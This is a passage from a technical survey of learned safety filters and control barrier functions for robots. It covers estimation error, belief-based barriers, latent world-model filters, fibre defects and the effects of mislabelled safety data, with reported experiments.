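Sensor errors attach labels to the wrong state. Suppose a demonstrator drives the car at 5 m/s, 3 m from the wall. That state is viable because the car needs 2.5 m to stop. If the sensor reads 0.6 m short, the recording shows the car at 2.4 m, and a state from which a crash is unavoidable gets a safe label. When the filter is running, the opposite error is the dangerous one, because a sensor that reads long makes the car appear to have more room than it does.

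Lindemann and colleagues assume an estimator that turns each measurement y into an estimated state x̂, with a known bound Δ_X on the distance between x̂ and the true state x. Let B(x, u) be the amount by which the robust derivative condition holds:

B(x, u) = ∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖)

The true state needs B(x, u) ≥ 0, but the controller can only evaluate B at x̂. If L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B near x̂ for a fixed u, then B(x, u) is at least B(x̂, u) − L_B·Δ_X. It is therefore enough to choose a control with

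B(x̂, u) ≥ L_B·Δ_X

A function h is called a robust output control barrier function if such a control exists at every measurement the system could make in the certified set. Lindemann and colleagues prove that a continuous controller that always satisfies this inequality keeps the true state, not just its estimate, in the certified set.

The extra term can make the condition too strict. For the car with h = d − v²/8 and γ = 0.5 per second, an error of up to 2 m in the distance alone makes the right side equal to 1. The filter then treats the wall as 2 m closer than estimated, which is reasonable. But if the car is stopped an estimated 1 m from the wall, B is 0.5 for every control, because braking cannot change h. The inequality fails even though the car is safe. The condition works much better for systems that can actively move away from the edge, for example by reversing or steering.

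Better coverage by demonstrations doesn't solve the problem. The covering argument requires the demonstrated measurements to lie close together. Lindemann and colleagues show that the effective spacing of these measurements is proportional to ε + Δ_X, where ε is the spacing of the estimated states. Adding demonstrations can shrink ε towards zero, but it doesn't change Δ_X.

### Lane keeping from a dashboard camera

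In the published version of this work, Lindemann and colleagues tested the approach on the lane-keeping task in CARLA. The four state variables are the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the path, and the angle to the path. A separate controller holds the speed at around 20 km/h. The demonstrations come from a conventional steering controller that receives the full state. They trained on data from a left turn on one course and also tested on another course.

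The researchers fitted a simple vehicle model and used simulations to estimate error bounds of 0.1 for both Δ_F and Δ_G. In the first experiment, the filter received the exact state and kept the car on the road from nearly all starting positions, with one collision on the unseen course.

In the second experiment, an 18-layer neural network estimated the sideways distance from a camera image, while the filter received the exact values of the other three variables. Based on the network's errors, Lindemann and colleagues set the bound Δ_X to 0.5 for sideways distances of up to 2 m on either side of the path. Errors were larger further out, but training failed to produce a valid barrier when the researchers raised the bound. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a car more than 2 m from the path.

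The camera-based filter strayed further from the path than the expert, as expected, since the expert had the exact state. On the unseen course, the filter did visibly better than a barrier trained with all three error bounds set to zero. This comparison supports including the error terms, but it covers only one task, and the results are plots without summary statistics.

The experiment doesn't establish the theoretical guarantee, because Lindemann and colleagues set the extra measurement term using the constants that worked best in testing, not proven bounds on L_B. They searched over the other settings until the car behaved satisfactorily, and they acknowledge that meeting every condition of the theorem was difficult. With their margin of 0.01 on the derivative condition and a camera error of 0.5, the theorem would require the condition to change by at most 0.02 per unit of state error,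 even with unlimited data and a sensor that neither stretches nor compresses distances, and very few useful barriers are that flat.

### When a measurement doesn't determine the state

All of this assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. Lindemann and colleagues argue that a camera image is enough to recover the position, and that a sequence of images is enough to recover the speed as well. But if a parked van blocks the camera's view, the image is the same whether or not a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the van, and the correct label for the car may differ between the two cases. A better estimator doesn't help, because the image doesn't contain the missing information.

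The usual solution is to label beliefs instead of states. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states, given all the measurements so far. Suppose the car's speed is known to be 20 m/s, but the belief about its distance to the wall is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m. The car can stop in time if the true distance is at least 40 m. For this to have a probability of at least 99%, the mean of the belief must be at least 40 + 2.33 × 2 ≈ 44.7 m. The label therefore depends on the uncertainty as well as the estimate. A belief with a mean of 43 m is labeled unsafe with this sensor, but would be labeled safe if the standard deviation fell to 1 m.

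Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, apply the barrier idea directly to normally distributed beliefs. If the safe states are those with a·x ≥ b, where a is a vector and b a number, their barrier for a belief with mean m and covariance matrix Σ is

h(m, Σ) = a·m − b − z·√(aᵀΣa)

where z depends on the acceptable probability δ of being outside the safe region. It is 1.28 for δ = 10% and 2.33 for δ = 1%. For a drone that moves along a line towards a wall at position 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and δ = 10%, the mean position must not exceed 1.36.

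Between measurements, the mean follows the dynamics model and the covariance usually grows, so h can fall even if the drone hovers. The filter requires a control that keeps h from falling too fast under these belief dynamics. When a measurement arrives, the belief jumps. A reading that puts the drone much closer to the wall than expected can immediately move the belief out of its safe set, and no control can prevent that.

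Training such a barrier from labelled beliefs would take a huge number of samples, because a system with n state variables has a belief with (n² + 3n)/2 variables, which is 27 for n = 6 and 90 for n = 12. Vahs and colleagues avoid this by writing the barrier as a formula. Their filter ran up to 1,000 times a second, and in experiments with a small quadrotor in wind it was safer than a filter that ignored the uncertainty.

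This barrier limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each moment, not over a whole flight. With δ = 1%, the probability of at least one violation over 100 independent moments would be 63%. Successive moments in a real flight are far from independent, so the true figure is probably much lower, but we can't tell from the guarantee how much lower.

The belief also has to be accurate. Vahs and colleagues compute it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that is exact for linear systems with normally distributed noise and approximate for others. If the true standard deviation is twice the filter's estimate, a nominal risk of 1% is actually about 12%.

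Later work bounds the probability of failure over a period of time instead of at each moment. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, represent the belief as a set of sample states, which can form several separate clusters, and use conformal calibration to bound the probability of failure over a finite horizon. For a risk of 1%, the method needs at least 99 samples. Their controller handled beliefs with more than 10,000 variables in real time. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) combines a reachability value function with a quadratic-program filter and also gives a high-probability guarantee for the true state over a finite horizon.

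Whether a system can avoid failure from a given belief also depends on what it can still learn. Vahs and colleagues tested their controller on a robot that didn't know its starting position and could locate itself only by bumping into walls. If the robot's belief is too spread out to certify any route to the goal, it can become safe after a few harmless bumps. They therefore train a separate controller to gather information while the barrier-based filter limits the risk.

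## Labels in a state space learned from images

The belief-based methods above still start from state variables that an engineer chose, such as distance and speed. For some failures, nobody can supply such a list. For example, a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets must not spill them, but the relevant state includes the bag's shape and the position of every sweet, and nobody can write down equations for how they all move. However, anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled.

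A world model makes such photographs usable for control through two parts that both learn from recordings. An encoder turns each camera image, often together with the robot's joint positions, into a list of numbers called the latent state z. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. The latent state replaces x, so labels apply to z and the certificate is a function of z. This adds a source of error, because the encoder may drop a variable that safety depends on. If it does, even perfect labels can't produce a correct certificate.

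### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some that end in failure.
2. Label each recorded image by whether it shows a failure.
3. Train a classifier ℓ(z) on the latent states of these images. It should be positive for safe images and negative for failures, and its hinge loss has the same form as the safe and unsafe terms of a barrier function's loss.
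4. Run the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion on the world model's predictions to find the latent states from which failure is unavoidable.
5. In use, predict the next latent state under the proposed action. If its value is too low, take the safest available action instead.

The labels in step 2 are geometric, and step 4 turns them into viability labels. It looks for a function V with

V(z) = (1 − β)·ℓ(z) + β·min{ ℓ(z), max over u in U of V(z⁺) }

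where z⁺ is the predicted next latent state and β is just below 1. A grid is out of the question, because even the latent state for a simple simulated car had 544 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore fit a network to V by reinforcement learning, using short runs that the world model simulates. For the car, each run starts from the latent state of a real image and stops after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far.

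ℓ and V differed in a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others. In one recording, the arm knocked over both outer blocks. V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip, but the classifier ℓ flagged only the last frame, at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues measured the errors on a Dubins car, which can only steer, with a round obstacle. A grid solver can find the exact answer for this system. The filter that worked from images gave false-safe labels to 0.3% of all states and false-unsafe labels to 2.1%. A network trained on the car's true position and heading gave 1.1% false-safe and 0.8% false-unsafe labels. Using images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here, and most of the errors were false-unsafe labels, which are less harmful. When the recordings contained only straight driving and left turns, the filter labelled states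 unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. A manoeuvre library without right turns would cause the same error.

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random motions, 150 clean lifts and 150 spills on a real arm. A deliberately poor controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, and the filter reduced this to 4, three of which lost a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented the bags similarly, while the dynamics network had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. They claim no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine.

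Labelling images in advance also fixes the definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure later with a single image. A latent state counts as a failure if it is similar enough to the latent state of that image, and conformal calibration sets how similar it must be. The world model's latent states often weren't informative enough for this comparison, because two images can be close in the latent space and still differ in what matters for safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network to bring out the features relevant to failure.

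### Variables that the camera doesn't show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two ways a latent state can be inadequate. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is failing now. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it has happened, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

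In their example of an estimation gap, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. An infrared camera supplied the labels, so they were correct. One filter received both infrared and ordinary colour images, and the other received only colour images. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of its 20 trials.

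The colour-only filter intervened at a lower temperature, on average, than the other filter, but its fallback action usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model often predicted overheating even in recordings where the robot lifted the pan. If every action seems to lead to failure, lifting looks no better than waiting, which probably explains why the fallback policy never learned to lift. False-unsafe predictions are usually less harmful than false-safe ones, but here they applied to the only action that could have prevented overheating.

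For the prediction gap, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. A colour image shows a spill clearly but not what is inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the colour-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A model that also received touch-sensor data from the gripper made this mistake once.

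A simulation in the same paper shows how a filter can exploit a gap in what the images show. A vehicle starts in a hot zone and must leave before it overheats, but the colour image shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left the zone. The colour-only filter stopped the vehicle inside the zone, where no image ever showed a failure, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the filter drove it out in time.

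### Measuring what an image reveals about the label

An engineer would like to find such gaps before running the robot. Kim and colleagues do this by estimating the mutual information between the image X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output predicts the probability of each label. Its average logarithmic loss on new data can't be lower than H(Y | X), apart from sampling error. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information, and dividing by H(Y) puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score can also mean that the information is present in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

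| Input | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: information | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.22 | 87.0% | 0.96 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 96.9% | 0.22 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.85 | 97.9% | 0.97 | 99.5% |

The colour camera's 87% accuracy on the wax is misleading because most of the data are safe. Suppose 10% of the images are unsafe, which is about the share in Kim and colleagues' test of predicted wax runs. A classifier that always outputs "safe" is then right 90% of the time. A classifier that always gives "unsafe" a probability of 10% has a loss equal to H(Y), which is 0.47 bits, so its information score is zero. Balanced accuracy also accounts for the imbalance, by averaging the accuracy on safe images and the accuracy on unsafe ones. It was 63% for the colour camera, compared with 50% for guessing.

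This test can't detect whether a model can anticipate failures. In the rice task, the colour camera scores 0.96 because it records every spill, yet the model based on it could not anticipate spills. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second test, in which the world model receives three frames and must predict whether the next 16 steps contain a failure. Overall accuracy again didn't reveal the difference, since both rice models were right about 98% of the time. But when they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time. In the wax task, the model with infrared was right in 94% of the disagreements.

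### The remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to give the robot the missing sensor. If that is too expensive, the sensor may still help during training. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues trained another world model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared image. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This training can't add information to the colour image, and the new encoder's information score was only 0.15. The training instead improved the prediction of what each action leads to. The filter learned that lifting is safer than waiting, but not how hot the wax is. Infrared brightness averaged 0.70 when the filter with infrared intervened. For the new filter, it averaged 0.52, with nearly three times the spread. If brightness rises linearly over the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, which fits the labelling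 threshold of 0.75 for 72 °C, these averages are about 71 °C and 67 °C. Intervening early does little harm when the robot only has to lift a pan once. In a task where the wax must reach 70 °C, it would often stop the robot from finishing.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the model and changed the threshold. They used the 50 recorded spills for conformal calibration, so that the filter should accept at most about 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The threshold could be a predicted spill probability of 24% for the model with touch, but it had to be 2% for the colour-only model because that model had assigned low probabilities to so many real spills.

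With a full bottle, both filters then let 7 of 50 pours end in a spill, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours and the colour-only filter allowed 9. The colour-only filter allowed almost the same share of pours from full bottles (14%) as from empty ones (18%) because it couldn't tell them apart, and it came close to the target by refusing most pours from both.

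### Fibres: different states with the same latent value

The fibre of a latent value z is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to z. Suppose an encoder for the braking car keeps the distance to the wall and drops the speed. The fibre over 30 m then includes the car at rest, at 10 m/s and at 20 m/s. With braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop within 30 m from any speed up to 17.3 m/s, so this fibre contains both viable states and states from which a crash is unavoidable.

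A filter that works from z cannot handle such a fibre correctly. Its decision depends only on the latent value and the proposed action, so a given action gets the same decision in any two states on the fibre. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the decision must be wrong for one of them. A larger network, more labels or a different threshold can only change which state gets the wrong decision.

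Two states can share a fibre because the sensors can't distinguish them, as with the full and the empty bottle, or because the encoder discards a difference that is visible in the image. A better encoder can fix only the second case. Many encoders receive several frames, from which they could recover speed, but ordinary training doesn't force them to keep it.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excludes a latent value from the latent safe set if the encoder maps any unsafe state to it, even if safe states map to it too. For the distance-only encoder and speeds of up to 30 m/s, the set contains only distances of at least 90 m, the stopping distance at full speed. A car parked 50 m from the wall is safe, but it falls outside the set because the encoder maps it to the same latent value as a car 50 m away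 that is moving too fast to stop.

They then prove when a barrier function on the latent state protects the real system. Let h(z) satisfy the derivative condition on the world model with α(h) = γh, and let L be its Lipschitz constant. Suppose that the real rate of change of z never differs from the predicted one by more than Δ. Then h falls at most LΔ faster than the model predicts:

h' ≥ −γh − LΔ

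At h = −LΔ/γ the right side is zero, so h can't fall further. If every latent value with h ≥ −LΔ/γ lies in the latent safe set, a system that starts at one of these values never becomes unsafe. Checking that the latent safe set contains all these values requires knowing which true states the encoder maps to the same latent value.

### The fibre defect

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary within a fibre. Let V(x) be the true safety margin, which for the car is again d − v²/(2a). Choose a reference state x_z on each fibre. The fibre defect is

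D(z) = the largest value of V(x_z) − V(x) over all reachable states x on the fibre

If the latent barrier never exceeds the true margin at the reference state, so that h(z) ≤ V(x_z), then every reachable state on the fibre satisfies

V(x) ≥ V(x_z) − D(z) ≥ h(z) − D(z)

With the parked car as the reference, V(x_z) is the distance. At speeds of up to 30 m/s the defect is 90 m, and the filter has to keep h = d at 90 m or more. If the car can never exceed 10 m/s, the defect is only 10 m. The defect from dropping a variable therefore depends on how much that variable can vary in use. Combined with the bound of Lutkus and colleagues, this means the true margin is never below −(LΔ/γ + D), where D is the largest defect on any reachable fibre. Since this lower bound is negative, the designer has to build both terms into the barrier as extra margin.

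Sometimes no margin is large enough. Suppose that a system has two variables with

x₁' = u and x₂' = x₂

and that its true margin is V = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2. The encoder keeps only x₁. The latent model x₁' = u is then exact, so Δ is zero. Start with x₁ = 0 and keep u at zero. If x₂ starts at 0, V stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.1, V = 1 − 0.05·eᵗ, which reaches zero after 3.0 seconds and then falls without limit. Both runs have the same latent states and the same controls at every moment. A barrier, an uncertainty score or a monitor of prediction errors therefore gives the same output for both, if it uses only those inputs.

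Mootz and colleagues show that this requires that the dropped variable not affect the latent state, that it grow, and that V keep falling as it grows. If the variable does affect the latent state, it can in principle be estimated from how z moves. If it decays, the defect stays finite. If V levels off, a fixed margin covers the worst case. For linear systems, they prove under some technical conditions that a finite margin exists exactly when V doesn't depend on any hidden component that grows.

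A pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a 4 m track illustrates the problem. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed predicts the pole's motion perfectly but omits the cart's position. In two simulated runs with identical latent states, one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

They also trained 60 small encoders for this system, half of them with an extra loss term that made the cart's position recoverable from z. The encoders with the term had a much lower estimated fibre defect, with a median of 0.03 compared with 0.80 for the others, on a scale where V is at most 1. Their prediction error was slightly higher on average, so it didn't identify the better encoders. The estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the term and for none of the 29 encoders without it that controlled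 the cart successfully. All 59 of these kept the cart on the track, so the difference lies in what one can prove about them, not in how they behaved. The encoders received the true state as input, which a camera-based system doesn't have.

### Counting the overlap in labelled data

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state and a numerical margin. Usually an engineer has only recorded transitions, each with a latent state, an action and a label. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) offers a quantity, the overlap, that can be counted from such data. The paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells, because two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

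They prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition in the data. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, including all the safe transitions in those cells, and their share is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells attains the bound.

The table shows this for 3,000 states of the car, spread evenly over distances of up to 100 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s. The car always brakes fully, so the action can be ignored. Each cell shows the number of safe states, then the number of unsafe ones.

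| Speed | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | 80–100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m/s | 167 / 33 | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| 10–20 m/s | 22 / 178 | 145 / 55 | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| 20–30 m/s | 0 / 200 | 0 / 200 | 46 / 154 | 129 / 71 | 191 / 9 |

If the encoder keeps distance and speed, six cells contain both safe and unsafe states. These cells hold 700 of the 2,100 safe states, so the overlap is 33%. If the encoder drops speed, each column becomes a single cell. All five columns contain unsafe states, so the overlap is 100%, and a filter that accepts no unsafe state must reject every state.

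Smaller cells separate these two cases further. With enough data, the overlap of the first encoder shrinks towards zero, because only cells on the boundary are mixed. The overlap of the second can't fall below about 86%, because every fibre closer than 90 m contains unsafe states. But if each cell is so small that it holds a single recording, the overlap is meaningless because it is zero for any encoder. Rare failures can also raise the overlap a lot. The nine unsafe states in the last cell of the table make a filter refuse 191 safe ones.

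### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each episode. The ball's position and speed come from separate sensors, but only the camera shows the block. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards, so the labels follow the same idea as the backup-set construction. The designs differ in where these labels enter:

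- The world model trains without labels, and a classifier learns them from its latent state.
- The world model trains on the labels as well as on prediction.
- A separate encoder trains on the labels alone, and the planner keeps the original world model.

All three filters used conformal calibration with a 2% limit on accepted unsafe actions.

| | Labels only in the classifier | Labels in the world model | Separate safety encoder |
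|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, if due to the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder's filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the others. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder's filter.

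The third row shows how an average can mislead. All three filters accept about 2% of unsafe actions, in line with their calibration. But most unsafe actions involve walls, and a filter can reject these by using the ball's position. The first filter met its 2% limit while accepting 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block.

To confirm that the block was missing from the latent state, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter was right about both scenes in none of the pairs, the second in 10% and the third in 86%. The images showed the block, so the first encoder had discarded it. Adding the labels to the world model's training barely helped, though the experiment used only one weight for the labels and one training run.

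The same type of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than when it received the separate encoder's 20 numbers. A low refusal rate therefore depends on more than how much information the latent state holds. The encoder probably helped partly by putting the relevant information in a form that a small classifier could use easily. The comparison covers a single environment, and the calibration used random actions, so its 2% limit doesn't strictly apply to the planner's actions.

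### Safe predictions in unfamiliar states

The dynamics network can be wrong even when the encoder keeps every relevant variable. World models tend to produce latent states like those in their training data, whatever action they receive. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a car that must stay out of a region that no training recording entered. When the world model simulated driving into the region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction wrongly labels the state just before the region as safe.

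The familiarity test that Yu and colleagues apply to the next state would miss this error, because the predicted state is familiar even though the combination of current state and action is not. Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere. To separate this disagreement from ordinary randomness, Seo and colleagues define the uncertainty u as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, u is zero.

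They then treat high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ sets the scale. Running reachability with this margin yields a filter that avoids known failures, unfamiliar situations, and states from which either is unavoidable.

In the car experiment, this filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. A version that judged only whether the predicted latent state was familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Raising the full filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 95% to 43%.

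Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. This limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions, and so limits false-unsafe labels. It does not limit false-safe labels, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations missing from the data.

They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

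| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Same, with uncertainty as failure | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The filter had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter, but it intervened far more often. An alternative that didn't separate lack of data from randomness had a slightly lower failure rate (18%), but 28% of its runs timed out. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the filter also prevented more collapses than the ordinary latent filter when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which the tower fell.

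### Adapting to observed prediction errors

Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adds a slippery zone to the car simulation, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training recordings. The networks' disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, because nothing in their input indicated that the car would move differently. The filter of Seo and colleagues therefore did not intervene, and the car hit an obstacle.

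At every step, Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error e, which is the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within q of the next predicted latent state. The filter is therefore almost unchanged when predictions are accurate and becomes more conservative as errors grow.

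The radius comes from a rule called adaptive conformal inference. It keeps a running error level αₜ and uses the corresponding quantile of past errors as q. After each step, the level changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, every miss lowers the level by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and every other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Unlike the conformal lemma used for fixed thresholds, this long-run average doesn't require exchangeable data. A separate calibration caps the radius, since very distant latent states may not correspond to anything real.

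In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. In a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the method had the fewest failures when the world model had only its natural errors. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model further, the filter of Seo and colleagues had fewer failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled, and it completed fewer runs than Cao and Bansal's method.

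They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying recorded successes and failures. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the dustpan forcefully, the ordinary latent filter prevented few failures, while the uncertainty-based filter and the new method prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new method. The search for the lowest V roughly doubled the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for the robot's 15 steps a second.

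The theorem behind the method is much weaker than these results. It bounds the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a 100-step run with the simulated arm's settings, this share is at most 47% with probability at least 95%. The bound concerns prediction errors, not collisions, and assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

The method also reacts only to errors that have already appeared. As in the earlier worn-brakes example, the first large error may come when it is too late to stop. If the encoder has dropped the relevant variable, the error may never appear. In the system where x₂ grows unseen, for example, the prediction error stays at zero while V falls without limit.

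## What mislabelled regions do to the guarantee

Wrong labels don't make a certificate meaningless, but they change what it proves. Let A be the labelled unsafe set, which contains every state that the labels mark as unsafe. The guarantee is a conditional statement about A. If

- h is negative everywhere in A,
- the derivative condition holds throughout the certified set, and
- the system starts in the certified set with a controller that always satisfies the condition,

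then the system never enters A.

Chen and colleagues give a short proof of a discrete-time version. In the sign convention used for h, they require h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ γ·h(xₖ) at every step, for some γ ≥ 0. Then h(xₖ) ≥ γᵏ·h(x₀) ≥ 0, and since no state in A has h ≥ 0, the system never enters A. Their theorem takes the unsafe set as given, so the proof does not depend on where the real obstacles are. To conclude that the system avoids failure, we also need h to be negative on the whole failure set. This follows if A contains the failure set, but checking h against A cannot show that it does.

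### Failure states missing from the labels

Suppose the car computes its distance d to the wall from a map that places the wall 3 m too far away. The true failure set is d < 3, but the labels mark only d < 0 as unsafe. With braking at 5 m/s², the barrier h = d − v²/10 is negative on the labelled set, and full braking keeps it constant, so it passes every check. A car that brakes as late as the certificate allows moves along h = 0, where v² = 10d, and hits the real wall at d = 3 with a speed of √30 ≈ 5.5 m/s.

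A filter that brakes earlier reduces the impact speed but doesn't prevent the crash. With γ = 0.5 per second and a driver who keeps trying to hold 20 m/s, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

The verifier in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) searches for states where the certified set extends beyond the specified safe set and states where the barrier condition fails. The 3 m strip in front of the mapped wall contains neither kind of counterexample, so someone has to measure the wall's position independently.

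If the engineers know the map is accurate to within 3 m, they can label every state with d < 3 unsafe, which for this car is the same as requiring h ≥ 3. But no reasonable margin covers an obstacle that the map leaves out. If a lorry has broken down 50 m in front of the wall, a car standing at that spot has h = 50.

### Safe labels on states that are already lost

Now suppose the failure set is correct, but a state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, is labelled safe. This label contradicts the other conditions, because a valid certified set can't contain such a state. *GCBF+* (2024), which trains barrier functions for large groups of robots, notes the same problem for whole regions. If the labelled safe set is not controlled forward invariant, no valid control barrier function is positive on all of it.

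An exact verifier with the correct dynamics therefore detects the error, unless training has already made h negative at that state. In that case, the certificate can be valid despite the wrong label.

The verifier may report the violation at a different state from the mislabelled one. Suppose h is positive at 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, and turns negative 10 m from the wall. A car braking fully from the first state reaches that point at 14.1 m/s, and the derivative condition fails around there. If someone relabels that state as unsafe and retrains, h turns negative earlier on the path, and the next counterexample appears further from the wall. This can continue until the counterexamples reach the mislabelled state. The counterexample-guided method stops at a time limit if it hasn't found a valid barrier, but a timeout doesn't show whether the labels contradict each other or the network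 needs more training.

Without a verifier, the contradiction only adds to the training loss, and the loss may be lowest when the network follows the wrong labels. Take the driver from the crash logs who brakes fully but a metre too late. Recorded every 0.1 seconds, the run contains 34 states from which the crash is unavoidable, and geometric labels mark them all as safe. Let the safe and unsafe margins both be m, set all weights to 1, and ignore α and the derivative margin. Two candidate functions then compare as follows:

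| | Safe term | Derivative term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = m at all 34 states, then −m in the wall | 0 | 20m | 20m |
| h just below zero at all 34 states, then −m in the wall | 34m | 10m | 44m |

The derivative term is large in both rows because h falls within a tenth of a second. The first function misclassifies all 34 states, yet its loss is less than half that of the second. The second has the lower loss only if the derivative term's weight is more than 3.4 times the safe term's. That factor equals the number of seconds the car spent in lost states, so it tends to be larger for faster cars.

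Yang and Sibai's loss can be zero for the wrong function, because their derivative term leaves out steps that end in an unsafe state, such as the last step into the wall.

### Unsafe labels on states that are safe

False-unsafe labels shrink the certified set, as when someone underestimates the brakes. They can also make correct safe labels look wrong. Suppose the map is right, but someone labels everything within 3 m of the wall unsafe. A car 41 m from the wall at 20 m/s is correctly labelled safe because it can stop in 40 m, but it would need 43 m to stay out of the labelled unsafe set. The verifier finds the same kind of conflict as it does for a false-safe label, so a conflict shows that the labels are inconsistent but not which one is wrong.

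A small false-unsafe region can also split the certified set. Suppose two rooms, each 10 m by 10 m, are connected by a doorway 1 m wide in a wall 0.2 m thick. No demonstrator went through the doorway, so the labels mark it as unsafe. Only 0.1% of the free floor area is mislabelled, and the certificate can be valid in each room. But a robot that starts in one room can never reach a goal in the other.

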